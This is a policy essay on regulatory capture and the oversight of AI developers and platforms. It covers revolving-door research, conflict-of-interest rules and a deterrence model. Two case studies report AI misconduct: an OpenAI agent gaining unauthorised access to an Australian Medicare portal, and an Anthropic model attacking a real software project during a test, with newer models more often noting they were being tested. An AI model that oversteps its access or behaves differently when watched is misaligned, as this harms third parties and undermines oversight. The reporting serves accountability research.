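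In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI, an unpaid post that runs until 31 March 2027. He remained chairman of the supervisory board of Siemens. While he is envoy, he has promised not to sit on the advisory boards of Google Cloud or C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* that the Commission sees no conflict in his Siemens role, although some lawmakers say that Siemens tried to weaken the AI Act.

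Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to publish the AI envoy's declaration of interests and its assessment of conflicts. The Commission said it had put specific safeguards in place, including for after he leaves, but gave no details when journalists asked (Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026)). Four campaign groups then demanded that it revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes a rule requiring each Commissioner to ensure that an adviser's outside activities do not conflict with the job.

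The groups also listed Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and of the investment fund Temasek. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory said he owned shares worth millions of euros in AI companies (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

How much this matters for oversight depends on what the envoy does. His main task is to speed up the use of AI in European industry, and an industrialist is a natural choice for that. A Commission spokesman said he was "there for the other side", meaning innovation rather than regulation. But according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, he will also help make innovation and the EU's legislative framework consistent with each other, which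 could easily include advice on loosening the AI Act. The Commission justifies choosing him by pointing to expertise it lacks. That is a good reason to consult him, but it does not explain why he needed an official post while chairing a company with a stake in the rules.

On 10 September, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry limited to the Commission's failure to answer the groups' letter (MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026)). A case dated 12 November, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), is about whether the appointment complied with the rules on staff and special advisers. The Ombudsman criticised a similar appointment in 2015, finding that the Commission had not properly dealt with concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who was advising the Commission's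 president.

### Moves between frontier developers and AI institutes

Government institutes that test frontier models recruit heavily from the companies that build them. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI's governance team and in 2025 also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. In April 2024 the US AI Safety Institute made Paul Christiano its head of AI safety. He had led research at OpenAI on making language models do what people want, then founded a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities.

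People have also moved from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic to run its work on socially beneficial uses of AI. In August 2024, while she was director, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their models before release. Rishi Sunak, who set up the British institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. The committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for either company until two years after he left office, a restriction that ended in July 2026.

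Nothing public suggests that Kelly or Sunak favoured a future employer while in office. The institutes test models and publish findings but, unlike Ofcom or the ICO, cannot fine anyone. A lenient tester could do harm by leaving out an awkward experiment or describing a worrying result mildly, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a small fine.

Staff hired from frontier developers may be less likely to favor industry than staff hired from social media companies. Many researchers who leave a developer for a government institute take a large pay cut, and some do it because they worry about what the companies are building. But the field is small, and the institute's testers and the developers' staff studied together, go to the same conferences and often share the belief that careful companies ought to stay at the frontier. An institute whose staff fear AI could still trust a developer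 too much because the people there share that fear.

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence that future jobs make officials lenient comes from American patent examiners, many of whom later join law firms that apply for patents for clients. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) compared how the same examiners treated applications from different firms. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them, such as those near where they had studied. The effect was strongest in years when the firms were recruiting. The extra patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited them less often.

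Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) found something similar in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*. They studied analysts at credit rating agencies who left to work for companies they had rated, and used other agencies' ratings of the same companies at the same time to estimate what an honest rating would have been. Before moving, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings by an average of a fraction of a step on the rating scale. They did not inflate the ratings of the other companies they covered, so general leniency cannot explain the result.

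Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American securities law, behaved quite differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia, Kevin Koh and colleagues (2015) followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, enforcement was tougher where the lawyers later left for private law firms, but the study found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

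The difference probably comes from who hires the staff and who can see their work. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC gains from a strict SEC, because strict enforcement brings it more clients. It can also judge an SEC lawyer's skill in open court. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner, and few people check individual grants. The rated companies also gained directly from a generous analyst.

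Oversight of frontier AI looks more like credit rating in this respect. A few specialists make technical judgements about a few large companies, much of the evidence is confidential, and their likely next employer is the company under review rather than a law firm. However, AI evaluators usually work in teams, which makes it harder for one person to bias a result. A prosecution that ended in court would be closer to the SEC's cases, but the European Commission has not yet fined a model provider under the AI Act.

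In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of published CVs to trace people moving between American banks and their federal and state regulators. They found that moves in both directions rose when enforcement was intense. If officials favoured banks to get jobs there, one would expect more of them to leave for banks when enforcement was lax. Lucca and colleagues thought their finding fitted better with a "schooling" theory, in which people join a regulator to learn rules that banks will later pay them to explain.

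That finding is evidence against a simple exchange of favours, but it uses state-level totals, which could hide individual officials who behaved like the patent examiners. The schooling theory also implies that officials have a reason to prefer complicated rules, because their market value depends on knowing them. The GPAI Code contains many duties to take "appropriate" measures, so people who know how the AI Office interprets that word will be very employable.

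These four studies deal mainly with people who leave, or with flows in general. In *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite studied people who had come from industry. They asked Australian nursing home inspectors, some of whom had worked in or managed nursing homes, about three attitudes that people tend to lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes face in meeting the standards, and being reluctant to get tough. The three were only weakly related, so an inspector who sympathised with managers could still enforce the rules. The attitudes were also weakly and inconsistently linked to having worked in the industry or hoping to work in it.

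This supports the case for hiring experienced people, with some reservations. The study relied largely on inspectors' self-reports. Australian nursing homes were also mostly small organisations, and an inspector who annoyed one could find work at another, whereas a tester who annoys a frontier developer has only a handful of other developers to work for.

Any of this research will be hard to repeat on AI regulators because they make so few decisions. Suppose an official approves 67 per cent of ordinary requests but 77 per cent of those from a future employer, which is about the gap found among patent examiners. A researcher would need roughly 310 decisions of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap by the usual statistical standard. The American patent office makes that many decisions in about one working hour, but a frontier regulator might not make them in a decade.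 Under the test for capture, a consistent difference between officials with and without industry ties counts as a sign of a link, but frontier regulators will rarely make enough decisions to show whether such a difference exists.

### The rules on recusal and cooling-off

If nobody can reliably detect leniency afterwards, much depends on rules that apply beforehand. The table compares three sets of these rules. The Commission's rules also cover the AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so its staff are subject to the general civil service rules.

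| | Ofcom | European Commission | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past employment | Staff declare relevant posts held in the last five years | Staff may not deal with matters in which a personal interest could impair their independence | Staff declare interests that could conflict with their work |
| Leaving for industry | Staff report a job offer they have accepted; the most senior report applications too | Staff report any new job for two years after leaving | For two years after leaving, senior staff, and others with relevant dealings, need permission |
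| Possible restrictions | Removal from certain work, or gardening leave | A ban or conditions, if the job relates to the last three years' work | A waiting period or conditions, often including a ban on lobbying government |

Ofcom's *Colleague Conflicts of Interest Policy* (2026) bars staff from directly owning shares in companies that Ofcom regulates, such as Meta, Amazon or Google's parent company, though they may hold them through funds they do not control. Staff must declare any shares that a former employer has promised them, but the ban applies only once they receive them. So someone could come from Meta and help regulate it while still waiting for Meta shares, unless a manager steps in. A similar exception at an AI regulator would matter even more, since much of a frontier researcher's pay may be in company shares whose value depends on what regulators do.

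The policy on future jobs is looser. A group director must tell the chief executive about applying for a specific role at a regulated company, or discussing one with a search agency. An ordinary director has to report only after accepting an offer, although Ofcom would appreciate hearing earlier. The rule for ordinary directors therefore misses the weeks or months when they are hoping for a job or negotiating one, which is when leniency like a patent examiner's would appear. A list of examples in an appendix does include "an expectation of a future interest", such as future employment, so a cautious director would report earlier anyway.

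Ofcom's policy mentions gardening leave, in which a departing employee stays at home on full pay, but sets no standard length for it. In November 2021 a minister told Parliament that Ofcom had used it for about six people in two years (Parallel Parliament's *Ofcom* (2021)). When Ofcom's general counsel resigned in June 2020 to join CityFibre, which builds broadband networks, she left at once but did not start the new job until January 2021, according to Cambridge Wireless (2020).

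The Office of Communications Act 2002 sets a separate rule for board members. A member with an interest in a matter must stay out of the discussion and the decision unless all the other members present agree to disregard the interest (Ofcom (2026)). Requiring unanimity is a real protection, though members may find it awkward to refuse a colleague.

The Commission has the strictest rules on departures. It can forbid a move, and it normally bars its most senior former officials from lobbying their old colleagues for 12 months. In one case, a manager with more than 20 years in the Commission's competition department told superiors in July 2021 about a possible conflict of interest involving a law firm, and the department took the manager off cases that involved the firm. In October the Commission approved the move on conditions, with a list of cases the manager could never work on. It updated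 the list after the manager left in January 2022.

The manager moved again in July 2024, to a multinational company. The two-year reporting period had ended, but the restrictions on past cases still applied. When the manager asked that November about a case that was not on the list, the Commission barred the manager from working on it because it judged the case closely related to earlier work. A transparency group complained about the second move, but the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission responded to concerns*, dated 5 November 2025, called the Commission's approach robust and found no maladministration.

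Lists of cases suit competition law, where officials work on identifiable mergers and investigations, but much of what an AI Office evaluator learns does not belong to any one case. Suppose an evaluator spends two years designing tests for whether a model will help with a cyberattack, and then joins a developer. The developer now employs someone who knows what the AI Office looks for and where its tests are weak, even if that person never handles a file about it. A waiting period helps because testing methods go out of date quickly, so six months away from the field would remove a good part of the advantage.

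The British rules for civil servants could impose such a wait, but they are weaker on enforcement. Since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on the jobs of the most senior officials, while departments handle everyone else, including nearly all of the institute's technical staff. A department has few ways to punish a former employee who ignores its conditions. It also has a reason to avoid harsh conditions. The institute recruits from developers that can pay far more than the civil service, and a researcher who expects to return to industry after two or three years may refuse a government job that would keep them out of work for months afterwards.

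## Routine contact and the regulator's dependence on company information

A regulator that never hired anyone from industry would still depend on companies for information. Ofcom cannot tell how a platform chooses what to show a child unless the platform explains it or hands over records, and no government can test an unreleased AI model unless the developer provides it. Officials on good terms with a company may learn more from it, but they may also hesitate to spoil the relationship.

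### What companies give and what they get

Ofcom uses "supervision" to mean managing its relationships with online services, reducing future risks and securing improvements. In reply to a freedom of information request, Ofcom said it would supervise only the services with the widest reach or the highest risk. SCL's *Ofcom sets out online safety priorities and roadmap* puts the number at 40, out of the tens of thousands that the Online Safety Act covers.

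A supervised company gives Ofcom the records of its risk assessments and receives feedback on where they fall short. Ofcom said in its *Online safety industry bulletin* (2025) that it would ask for the next set of records between 1 May and 31 July 2026 and take enforcement action against companies that had not made necessary improvements. Between feedback and enforcement, Ofcom sends warning letters and meets with companies, and companies promise to improve.

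Ofcom's supervision directors, Anna Lucas and Richard Wronka, describe two cases in *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026). Snap, the company behind Snapchat, submitted an assessment of illegal content that Ofcom thought misrepresented the risks. Ofcom believed it had grounds for enforcement action, but gave Snap a final chance to address its concerns instead of opening a formal investigation. X made commitments to protect British users better from illegal hate and terrorist content, and Ofcom is now checking whether X keeps them.

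The directors defend working this way because investigations are slow and a conversation can reduce harm sooner. They admit that it works only with companies that are willing to engage and that keep their promises. Ofcom also uses its enforcement powers. In April 2026 it wrote publicly to the services most used by children, and after Snap, Meta and Roblox had promised new measures against grooming, it opened an investigation into TikTok. In the Act's first 18 months, Ofcom investigated more than 100 platforms and fined 10 providers a total of just over £6 million, an average of about £600,000, which is negligible for a company of Meta's size.

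eSafety also makes informal requests before using its legal powers. In April 2024, after a teenage boy stabbed a bishop in a Sydney church, it worked informally with several platforms to remove footage of the attack but served formal notices on Meta and X. It met Character.AI in September 2025, a month before sending the company a legal notice, and it approached the nudify service before finding a breach. An informal request costs little and often gets a quick result. But a company can ignore it, and the public may never learn that eSafety made it.

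Frontier developers have a looser relationship with the government institutes that test their models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The British institute has similar voluntary arrangements. The companies get free testing by specialists, some of whom know things about weapons or cyberattacks that company staff may not. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that the company had fixed them within one business day.

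| Relationship | The company gives | The company gets | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's supervision | Risk assessments, answers and promises of change | Individual feedback, and often a chance to improve before an investigation | Selected examples, progress reports, enforcement decisions without confidential details |
| eSafety's informal requests | Removal of material, or answers to questions | A chance to avoid a formal notice | Announcements that eSafety chooses to make, and documents released later |
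| Testing agreements with the institutes | Early access to models, sometimes with safeguards removed | Expert testing and advice | Some test results, often after release |

The last column matters for judging capture. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, in both cases after the company had released the model. Readers could learn what the testers had found, but too late to object to the release, and they could not tell whether the testers had asked for more time or access than they got.

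### What Ofcom can check, and with whom it meets

The law gives Ofcom ways to check what companies tell it. Ofcom can demand information, interview staff, carry out audits and bring in an independent expert to examine a company. It also gathers evidence from charities, journalists and the police. It compared Snap's assessment with other evidence before objecting.

The regulator needs to check companies' accounts of their own risks because these can be very favourable. When Ofcom reviewed the first risk assessments in December 2025, no service had rated itself as high risk for exposing children to suicide or self-harm content, according to Wired-Gov's *Ofcom publishes first post-OSA assessment of the tech sector*. Ofcom suggested that some providers had given weak reasons for low ratings. Australia's AI services also rate their own risk, so eSafety may well face the same problem when it sees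 their reasoning.

A regulator needs staff to check what companies tell it. In April 2025 Mark Bunting, an Ofcom director, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Ofcom had about 70 people in its supervision unit and 40 in its technology team (*Oral evidence*, 2025). If it supervised 40 services at the time, it had fewer than two supervisors for each. Bunting was nonetheless confident that Ofcom had the resources it needed, and one committee member replied that she had never met a regulator who said so.

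The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, recalled that when she worked at Ofcom, the largest company it regulated was BT, worth about £10 billion, and the regulator's budget was £140 million. She said Meta and Google were now worth $3.2 trillion together, and put the joint budget of Ofcom and the ICO, the data protection regulator, at about £300 million. On her figures, BT was worth about 70 times Ofcom's budget, while Meta and Google are worth about 8,000 times the joint budget. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since a company's market value is not the amount it can spend on disputes with regulators. But it does suggest that Meta and Google could afford to contest any decision they cared about.

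John Edwards, the information commissioner, denied that companies' legal resources worried him, but said an aggressive approach, "chasing after every passing car", would leave the ICO tied up in litigation and unable to achieve anything. In 2022 he had fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, more than £7 million. Clearview appealed and won on a point of law. The tribunal then took a year to consider the ICO's request for permission to appeal, and Edwards doubted that the case would end within his five-year term. A regulator in that position has good reasons to prefer a negotiated improvement even if it has no sympathy for the company, though an outsider who saw only the lack of fines could mistake this for capture.

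Ofcom made that mistake easier to make by refusing to say whom it met. Onwurah told Bunting that organisations had used freedom of information requests to try to get a list of Ofcom's meetings with technology companies. He answered that a running commentary on conversations with individual companies was inadvisable. She said she wanted only to know "who you are meeting when", and asked him to explain in writing why Ofcom could not tell her.

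Lucas and Wronka have since defended confidentiality more fully, arguing that British legal limits on what Ofcom may disclose about the companies it regulates encourage those companies to be candid. That is a fair reason to protect the contents of a risk assessment, but a poor one for withholding a list of dates and company names, which British ministers already publish for their own meetings. Ofcom's new chair, Ian Cheshire, has announced a review of its online safety work that will consider greater transparency.

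Ofcom publishes some results of its private discussions. Its *Online safety industry bulletin* (2026) describes a report of 21 May on how Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snap, TikTok, YouTube and others responded to its demands on children's safety. Such a report helps parents and campaigners judge whether a company's promise is worth having, but they also need to know what Ofcom first asked for, because a regulator can describe almost any concession as a success if nobody knows its original demand.

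### When friendly supervision works

Regulators and companies can both gain from cooperating even when companies are not public-spirited. In 1984 the political scientist John Scholz analysed regulation as a repeated game in which, each round, a firm complies or evades and an agency enforces the rules flexibly or strictly. In a single round, each can gain by taking advantage of the other. But if they expect to keep meeting, both can do better with compliance and flexible enforcement than with evasion and strict enforcement.

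The legal scholar Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, a co-author of the Australian nursing home study, turned this idea into advice for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They pictured enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, warnings and civil penalties above it, and criminal penalties and loss of a licence near the top. A regulator should start with persuasion, move up if the firm does not respond, and come back down when it does. The possibility of severe penalties makes persuasion more effective.

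How well this works depends on how often the regulator catches evasion. Suppose a firm earns R in each round by complying and T in a round when it evades unnoticed. Once the regulator catches it, strict enforcement begins and the firm earns P in every later round. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. The firm values each round at a fraction D of the one before, and the regulator catches evasion with probability q.

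By evading once, the firm gains T − R now. If the regulator catches it, the firm loses R − P in every later round. Those losses are worth D(R − P) + D²(R − P) + … today, which adds up to D(R − P)/(1 − D). The firm has no reason to evade if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

qD(R − P)/(1 − D) ≥ T − R

Dividing both sides by everything except q gives the lowest detection rate at which compliance pays:

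q ≥ (T − R)(1 − D) / (D(R − P))

The same condition rules out repeated evasion, because a firm that has not been caught faces the same choice in every round.

If R is 3, P is 1 and D is 0.9, getting caught lowers the firm's payoff by 18 in present value. When T is 5, the firm gains 2 by evading, so a detection rate of 2/18, or about 0.11, is enough to deter it. When T is 21, the firm gains 18, and the regulator has to catch it every time. Above 21, even certain detection would not deter it. The table keeps R at 3 and varies the other numbers.

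| Situation | T | P | D | Lowest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest gain from evasion | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Large gain from evasion | 21 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Modest gain, but the firm cares much less about the future | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Modest gain, but strict enforcement hurts little | 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.44 |
| Large gain, with a heavy penalty | 21 | −7 | 0.9 | 0.20 |

Friendly supervision is appealing partly because it saves money on inspections, since officials don't have to check everything a cooperative firm tells them. The inequality limits how much they can leave unchecked. A regulator that catches one case in nine can be friendly if the firm's gain from evasion is modest. If the gain is large, the regulator needs very good detection or a much heavier penalty, and without either it is relying on the firm to act against its own interest.

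Cooperation may be harder to sustain with frontier developers. Skipping a safety test could let a company release a model weeks before its rivals, which might be very valuable. A company that expects the next two or three years to decide who leads the industry will also care less about its relations with a regulator in ten years. The testing institutes cannot fine anyone, so the worst they can do is publish a bad result or stop helping, as in the fourth row. But a developer caught concealing a danger would also face a bad reaction from its large investors and corporate customers.

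The model treats strict enforcement as permanent, but Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to forgive firms that reform, which would weaken deterrence. If strict enforcement lasted only one round, a firm in the first case would gain from evasion even if it were certain to be caught. If it lasted two rounds, the regulator would need to catch evasion about 58 per cent of the time to deter it. The model also leaves out managers who obey the law because they think it is right. Harsh treatment can make them resentful and less open, so a regulator might get less information by threatening them. This is an important argument for starting with persuasion, but it helps only if the regulator can tell these managers apart from those who are pretending.

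Capture affects the model through q, the chance that the regulator notices evasion and then acts. An official who sees a worrying test result and too readily accepts a friendly company's explanation lowers q, as a missing test would. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the repeated meetings and discretion that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate also let them become too close. Their remedy was tripartism, which gives a public interest group the same information and standing as the regulator and the firm.

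### Research on information and influence in AI policy

Some direct evidence exists on how companies influence AI policy, though it concerns lawmaking and consultations more than supervision. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

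The experts mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials think about, in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, management of what information reaches officials in 9, and cultural capture through the industry's high status in 7. Most of the experts feared that influence would lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory and much of the public debate concern strict rules that keep out competitors.

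Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against saying so while the debates continue. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the institutes signed their testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so they cannot show how those agreements worked out. They also record experts' beliefs about influence, and the list of mechanisms may have prompted some of the answers. The high count for agenda-setting still matters, because a regulator can check every fact a company supplies and still let the company decide which questions to ask.

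In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten American agencies. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. If companies overwhelm officials with technical material, as Wagner's theory of information capture suggests, one might expect their comments to cite the most sources.

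Comments from businesses cited fewer sources than those from any other group except individuals. Comments of the same length from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

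That conclusion is reasonable but limited. Wagner's main concern was the volume of material, but this comparison holds length constant, and businesses submitted more comments than any other group. The researchers also left out supplementary attachments such as reports, which can overwhelm an agency with material. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so companies may leave the detailed argument to the associations that represent them.

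The study also found that 38 organisations produced 55 per cent of self-citations, in which commenters cite their own work. These were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An agency that wants independent evidence should therefore check who produced each source, whoever submits it, rather than simply discount evidence from industry.

Nobody knows what effect these comments had, since many of the consultations have not led to a rule. More importantly, anyone can read a public comment and reply to it. A company that wanted to mislead a regulator would probably do better in a private meeting, so Dickinson's point that the firms supplying the expertise have their own interests matters more there. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader view, searching news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate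 influence. It identified 27 established patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News reports can show that companies use a method, but they are a poor way to find out how often it works, because journalists have little reason to write about failed lobbying.

### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

In 2026, the Australian government depended on OpenAI to report the company's own failure. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in internal use gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government on 10 September. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

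Documents that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament in November show that the delay had two parts. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. For up to 54 days before that, nobody at OpenAI seems to have known about the incident, so better monitoring could have helped but goodwill could not. OpenAI then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the government.

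At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited to speak to those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that this was wrong and that it is better to share partial information early. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. In the model's terms, the government's own chance of detecting the breach was close to zero.

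Friendly relations did not speed up disclosure. OpenAI had launched a national partnership programme, OpenAI for Australia, the previous December (OpenAI, 2025). Earlier in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Altman may not have known about it, but in that case the company's most senior contact with the government could not have passed on a warning.

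The government was slow too. OpenAI sent its email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it about a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing. Meanwhile, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

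Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, expressed disappointment to Altman (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026) and said publicly that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to work with Australia on how developers should disclose such incidents.

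OpenAI searched its own records, found an embarrassing breach that no one else had noticed, and reported it, so it would be unfair to conclude that it tried to hide the breach. By October it had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. But because disclosure depended on goodwill, the company whose reputation was at risk chose when to tell them and how much to say. At the same hearing, Dave Orr of Anthropic said his company had found no similar cases involving Australian government systems, "and we have looked". The committee had no way to check this, though it may well be true.

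The reaction to OpenAI's disclosure also gives companies a reason to hide breaches. OpenAI came forward and then faced calls for legal action, while a company that kept quiet about a similar breach would have faced no consequences. If Australia punishes the breach, it should punish concealment much more heavily, or the next company may disclose less. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting, which the government is considering.

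### The British institute's findings about an Anthropic model

In July 2026, during a test run by Britain's AI Security Institute, an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, attacked a real software project outside the test. Because the test was its own, the institute did not have to wait for a company to report the failure. The institute said that no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published in October, describes how it replayed the scenario to find out why the model had behaved that way.

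The findings were unflattering to Anthropic. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though, when asked separately, it often described such an attack as harmful. Anthropic published its own assessment the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

This is useful evidence against the fear that a tester who depends on a company for access will keep quiet about bad results. The institute published the bad results even though it has no legal right to Anthropic's models and Anthropic could respond to criticism by giving it less access or time. Anthropic didn't dispute that the behaviour was serious. If a developer accepts public criticism and keeps supplying its models, both sides are doing roughly what defenders of cooperation hope for.

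The circumstances made publication easier than usual, though. The attack reached people outside the institute, so staying silent would have been risky. The institute also had to explain its mistake of running the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and a close look at the model's behaviour drew some attention away from that. Anthropic could point to the finding that its newer models attacked less, although they more often said they were being tested, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

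A harder test of independence would be a worrying result, known only to the institute and the developer, about a model the developer was about to release. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens or what the institute does about it. They could learn more if the institute published which models it had tested, when, and with what access, even where it kept the results confidential.

The institute could investigate the July incident because it had run the test and could repeat it. The Australian government had only OpenAI's email and whatever its own staff could reconstruct afterwards. But the institute keeps this advantage only while Anthropic gives it models to test, and Anthropic can stop because the agreement is voluntary.

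## Whether companies keep commitments they helped write

Defenders of co-regulation expect companies to follow rules more readily if they helped write them. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what the same companies would have done without the rules. The best-known attempt looked at the American chemical industry, where the law required plants to report their pollution whether or not their owners had promised to reduce it.

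### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared strict new laws, and over the next few years their trade associations set up a programme called Responsible Care. The American association required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on areas such as pollution prevention and plant safety, and they reported their own progress. In the early years no outsider checked those reports, and the association did not expel members for falling short.

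The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in "Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions" (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions that American plants must report by law. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant's pollution with that of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Then they compared how members' and non-members' plants changed from year to year, up to 1996.

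Pollution fell across the industry, but King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. If anything, members improved more slowly. Members had tended to pollute more for their size to begin with, so the programme seems to have attracted companies that needed a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

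Later research supports part of that conclusion. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in 2003 and found that a credible threat of expulsion seemed to discourage heavy polluters from joining. In 2013 the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for which companies chose to join Responsible Care. They estimated that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants owned by non-members.

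The same two economists found much better results for accidents. They estimated that the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of more than two-thirds. One likely reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may keep a promise even if there is no penalty for breaking it, when breaking it would hurt them.

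Frontier developers' promises probably divide in a similar way. A developer loses a great deal if someone steals its model, so it has its own reasons to keep a promise to guard against theft. It has much less reason to keep a promise to delay a profitable release while testers finish their work.

### The EU's disinformation code

Platforms and advertising companies wrote the EU's first code on disinformation in 2018. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The Commission had convened a panel of media companies, campaigners and academics to comment on the draft, and the panel objected that it had no measurable goals or means of enforcement.

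The code's monitors ran into that problem. In 2020 the EU's network of national media regulators reported that the platforms' accounts of their own work were too general, and contained too little data on individual countries, to verify. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2021 that the code had failed to hold platforms accountable. The Commission then oversaw a much more detailed version, which companies signed in June 2022. It had 44 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and signatories could choose which to accept.

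Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. That September the monitoring company TrustLab published a pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, which reported that disinformation was easiest to find on Twitter, by then called X. But X had also dismissed many of its moderators, so its result cannot show what the code achieved on the other five platforms. In June 2025 the European Digital Media Observatory, an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reviewed what Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok had done in the first half of 2024. It found that they had only partly kept their commitments and had given little evidence that their measures worked.

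The code became a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act on 1 July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but the largest platforms must hire independent auditors, who now have to check whether each platform keeps the commitments it has accepted. Before the change, Google withdrew from all its commitments on fact-checking, and Microsoft also shortened its list of commitments. The campaign group Democracy Reporting International counted 31 per cent fewer measures on the large platforms' lists in January 2025 than in 2022.

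The prospect of audits is one obvious explanation, but there are others. Google had told the Commission that adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos did not suit its services. A new EU law on political advertising would soon overlap with parts of the code. Political opposition to fact-checking had also grown in the United States, and Meta announced that January that it would end its programme there.

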